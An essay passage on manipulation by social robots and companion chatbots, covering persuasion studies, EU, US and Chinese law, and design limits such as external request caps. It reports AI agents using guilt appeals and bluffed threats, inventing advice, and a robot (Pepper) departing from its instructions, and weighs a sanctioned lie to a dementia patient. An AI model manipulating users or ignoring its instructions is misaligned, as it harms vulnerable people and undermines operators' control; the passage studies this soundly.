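If a tactic appears in one conversation in 50, an auditor who checks twelve conversations has a 78% chance of missing it. The auditor would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

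Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, propose a Knowledge-based Persuasion Model to explain such behaviour. In their model, what the machine knows shapes how it tries to persuade, which in turn shapes how people respond. This knowledge covers the machine itself, including its role and personality, as well as the user, the topic and the situation. Designers can change what a robot knows through instructions, further training or documents it can look up, though they can't fix its exact words.

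A preliminary online experiment supports part of this. In it, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment with a chat agent based on GPT-4. They followed its advice more when it had information about them or about the topic. Giving it a more assertive, outgoing personality made no reliable difference. Without information about the topic, it sometimes invented recommendations. The experiment did not use a robot, and its main analysis left out the agent's wording because researchers lack reliable ways to measure it.

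The kind of knowledge that raises the most worry about manipulation is a robot's knowledge of its user. A robot that knows its owner is recovering from a fall can suggest a suitable exercise, but it can also say "Your daughter would be so disappointed if you fell again." Withholding personal data gives the robot less to exploit but makes its advice worse. The robot can still learn about people's worries as they talk, as happened with the customers in Jiang and colleagues' scenarios.

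### What the law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is.

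The table applies these conditions to a threat from the station study and to a guilt appeal like those of the companion apps, but spoken by a home robot.

| Condition | Cleaning robot: "… otherwise I have to call the security service!" | Home robot: "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not if the robot can call security, because the threat is open; yes if it is bluffing | Probably, because the robot has no such need |
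| Exploited vulnerability | Not with an ordinary traveller | Possibly, with a child or a person with dementia |
| Distorted behaviour | Possibly, if the traveller moves only because of a bluff | Possibly, if the person stays because of the plea |
| Significant harm | No, the traveller loses a little time | Not from one evening; possibly from months of pleading, if the person loses sleep or friends |
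| Likely result | Not banned | Not banned for one plea; arguable for a lasting pattern |

It is unclear whether loneliness would count as a vulnerable situation under Article 5(1)(b), because the Act's introductory text gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples.

The harm condition also makes the ban hard to enforce using experimental evidence. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, so they measure small effects, such as participants giving up part of a bonus. An experiment can show that a robot's plea changes decisions, but a regulator would need evidence from real use to show serious harm.

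The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The ban applies even without proof of harm. A robot has no livelihood, but a shop robot that said "They will scrap me if you don't buy this" would come close to breaking this rule.

American state laws on companion chatbots barely address emotional pressure. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.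 As passed, neither law bans a chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human probably do little to counter pleas that work on people who already know this.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, but the December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator dealt with emotional pressure much more directly than the final text. The draft prohibited providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation and from setting "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. It also required companion services to let users leave without obstruction. Under that wording, a plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be hard to defend even if it did no serious harm. Only the final text binds companies, so the draft is a better guide to the regulator's aims than to companies' exact duties.

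### Limits that designers can build in

Designers can cap repeated requests without waiting for proof of significant harm. The robot could ask once, give a reason if the person hesitates, and then stop until something changes. This would reduce compliance somewhat, since nagging raised it in the kitchen study. But part of that increase comes from people who give in to end the nuisance, as one woman in the virtual kitchen did.

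The cap on requests should not depend on the language model's instructions alone. In the pilot, Pepper twice gave up persuading although its instructions told it to go on, and a robot told to stop after one refusal might also disobey and carry on. An ordinary program outside the model can count requests and block the next one. The researchers suggest similar controls, such as a second language model that supervises the first.

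The robot also has to recognise a refusal. In the pilot, 39% of the spoken inputs contained a speech recognition error, though people often didn't notice because the robot's answer still made sense. Mishearing "no" matters more than mishearing a number of grams. Pressing a button, raising a hand, walking away or staying silent after a request should all count as refusal. Nobody should have to give a reason or confirm twice.

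A ban on false claims of suffering would rule out "I'm scared" and "I need you" but allow true statements of need, such as "My battery is low" or "I haven't saved your data yet." The jelly bean game suggests that telling people the robot has no feelings is a weaker remedy. The ban would also rule out some useful pretense in play and teaching. A robot dog that whimpers when a child kicks it may teach the child to be gentle, though a true warning such as "Stop, you'll break me" might work as well.

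Designers can also add warnings to chatbots. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed people a warning as a manipulative reply appeared, compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7%. Asking people to write a response to the warning did not help further, and briefing them beforehand made no reliable difference. Each group had about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### When pressure may be justified

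Strict limits on pressure are hardest to justify in an emergency. A robot evacuating people from a burning building shouldn't stop after two polite requests, because their safety matters more than their feeling of freedom. Limits designed for a robot vacuum cleaner can also protect the wrong person when someone is harming others. If a smoker on a hospital ward ignores a request and the robot doesn't press further, the smoker avoids discomfort while patients remain exposed to the smoke. Onlookers in the android study seemed to accept this argument, since they favoured displeasure or anger when someone broke a rule that protected other people.

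Companies could easily abuse such an exception. The robot that kept people renaming files told them it was "essential" to continue, and a company could likewise describe a sales target as a matter of wellbeing. An exception should therefore apply only when someone other than the operator can verify the danger, the stated consequence will really follow, and the target can reach the person responsible for the decision. A hospital could then let its robot say "I'm calling a nurse" and call one, but would have no reason to let it pretend to be hurt.

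Pressure isn't effective just because it is justified. In the lift experiments, fewer people gave way when the robot gave an order than when it made an appeal, although it gave the same reason in both cases. People may obey orders more readily in a real emergency, when staying is more dangerous and they give up less by moving, but the experiments didn't test that. If there is time, the robot should probably ask and explain first. Otherwise, it can say "Fire on this floor, leave by the stairs", which combines an order with a reason and takes about three seconds.

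The hardest case is a person who can't weigh reasons. Suppose a woman with dementia tries to go out alone on a freezing night. Explanations don't stop her and a command frightens her, but she might stay if the robot said it was afraid to be alone. This claim of suffering would be false, but it might save her life. Human carers face the same choice when they consider comforting a patient with a lie. If anyone allows a robot to lie this way, it should be the people who know her and are responsible for her care. They should decide in advance, for that situation only, and the robot should alert one of them whenever it tells the lie.
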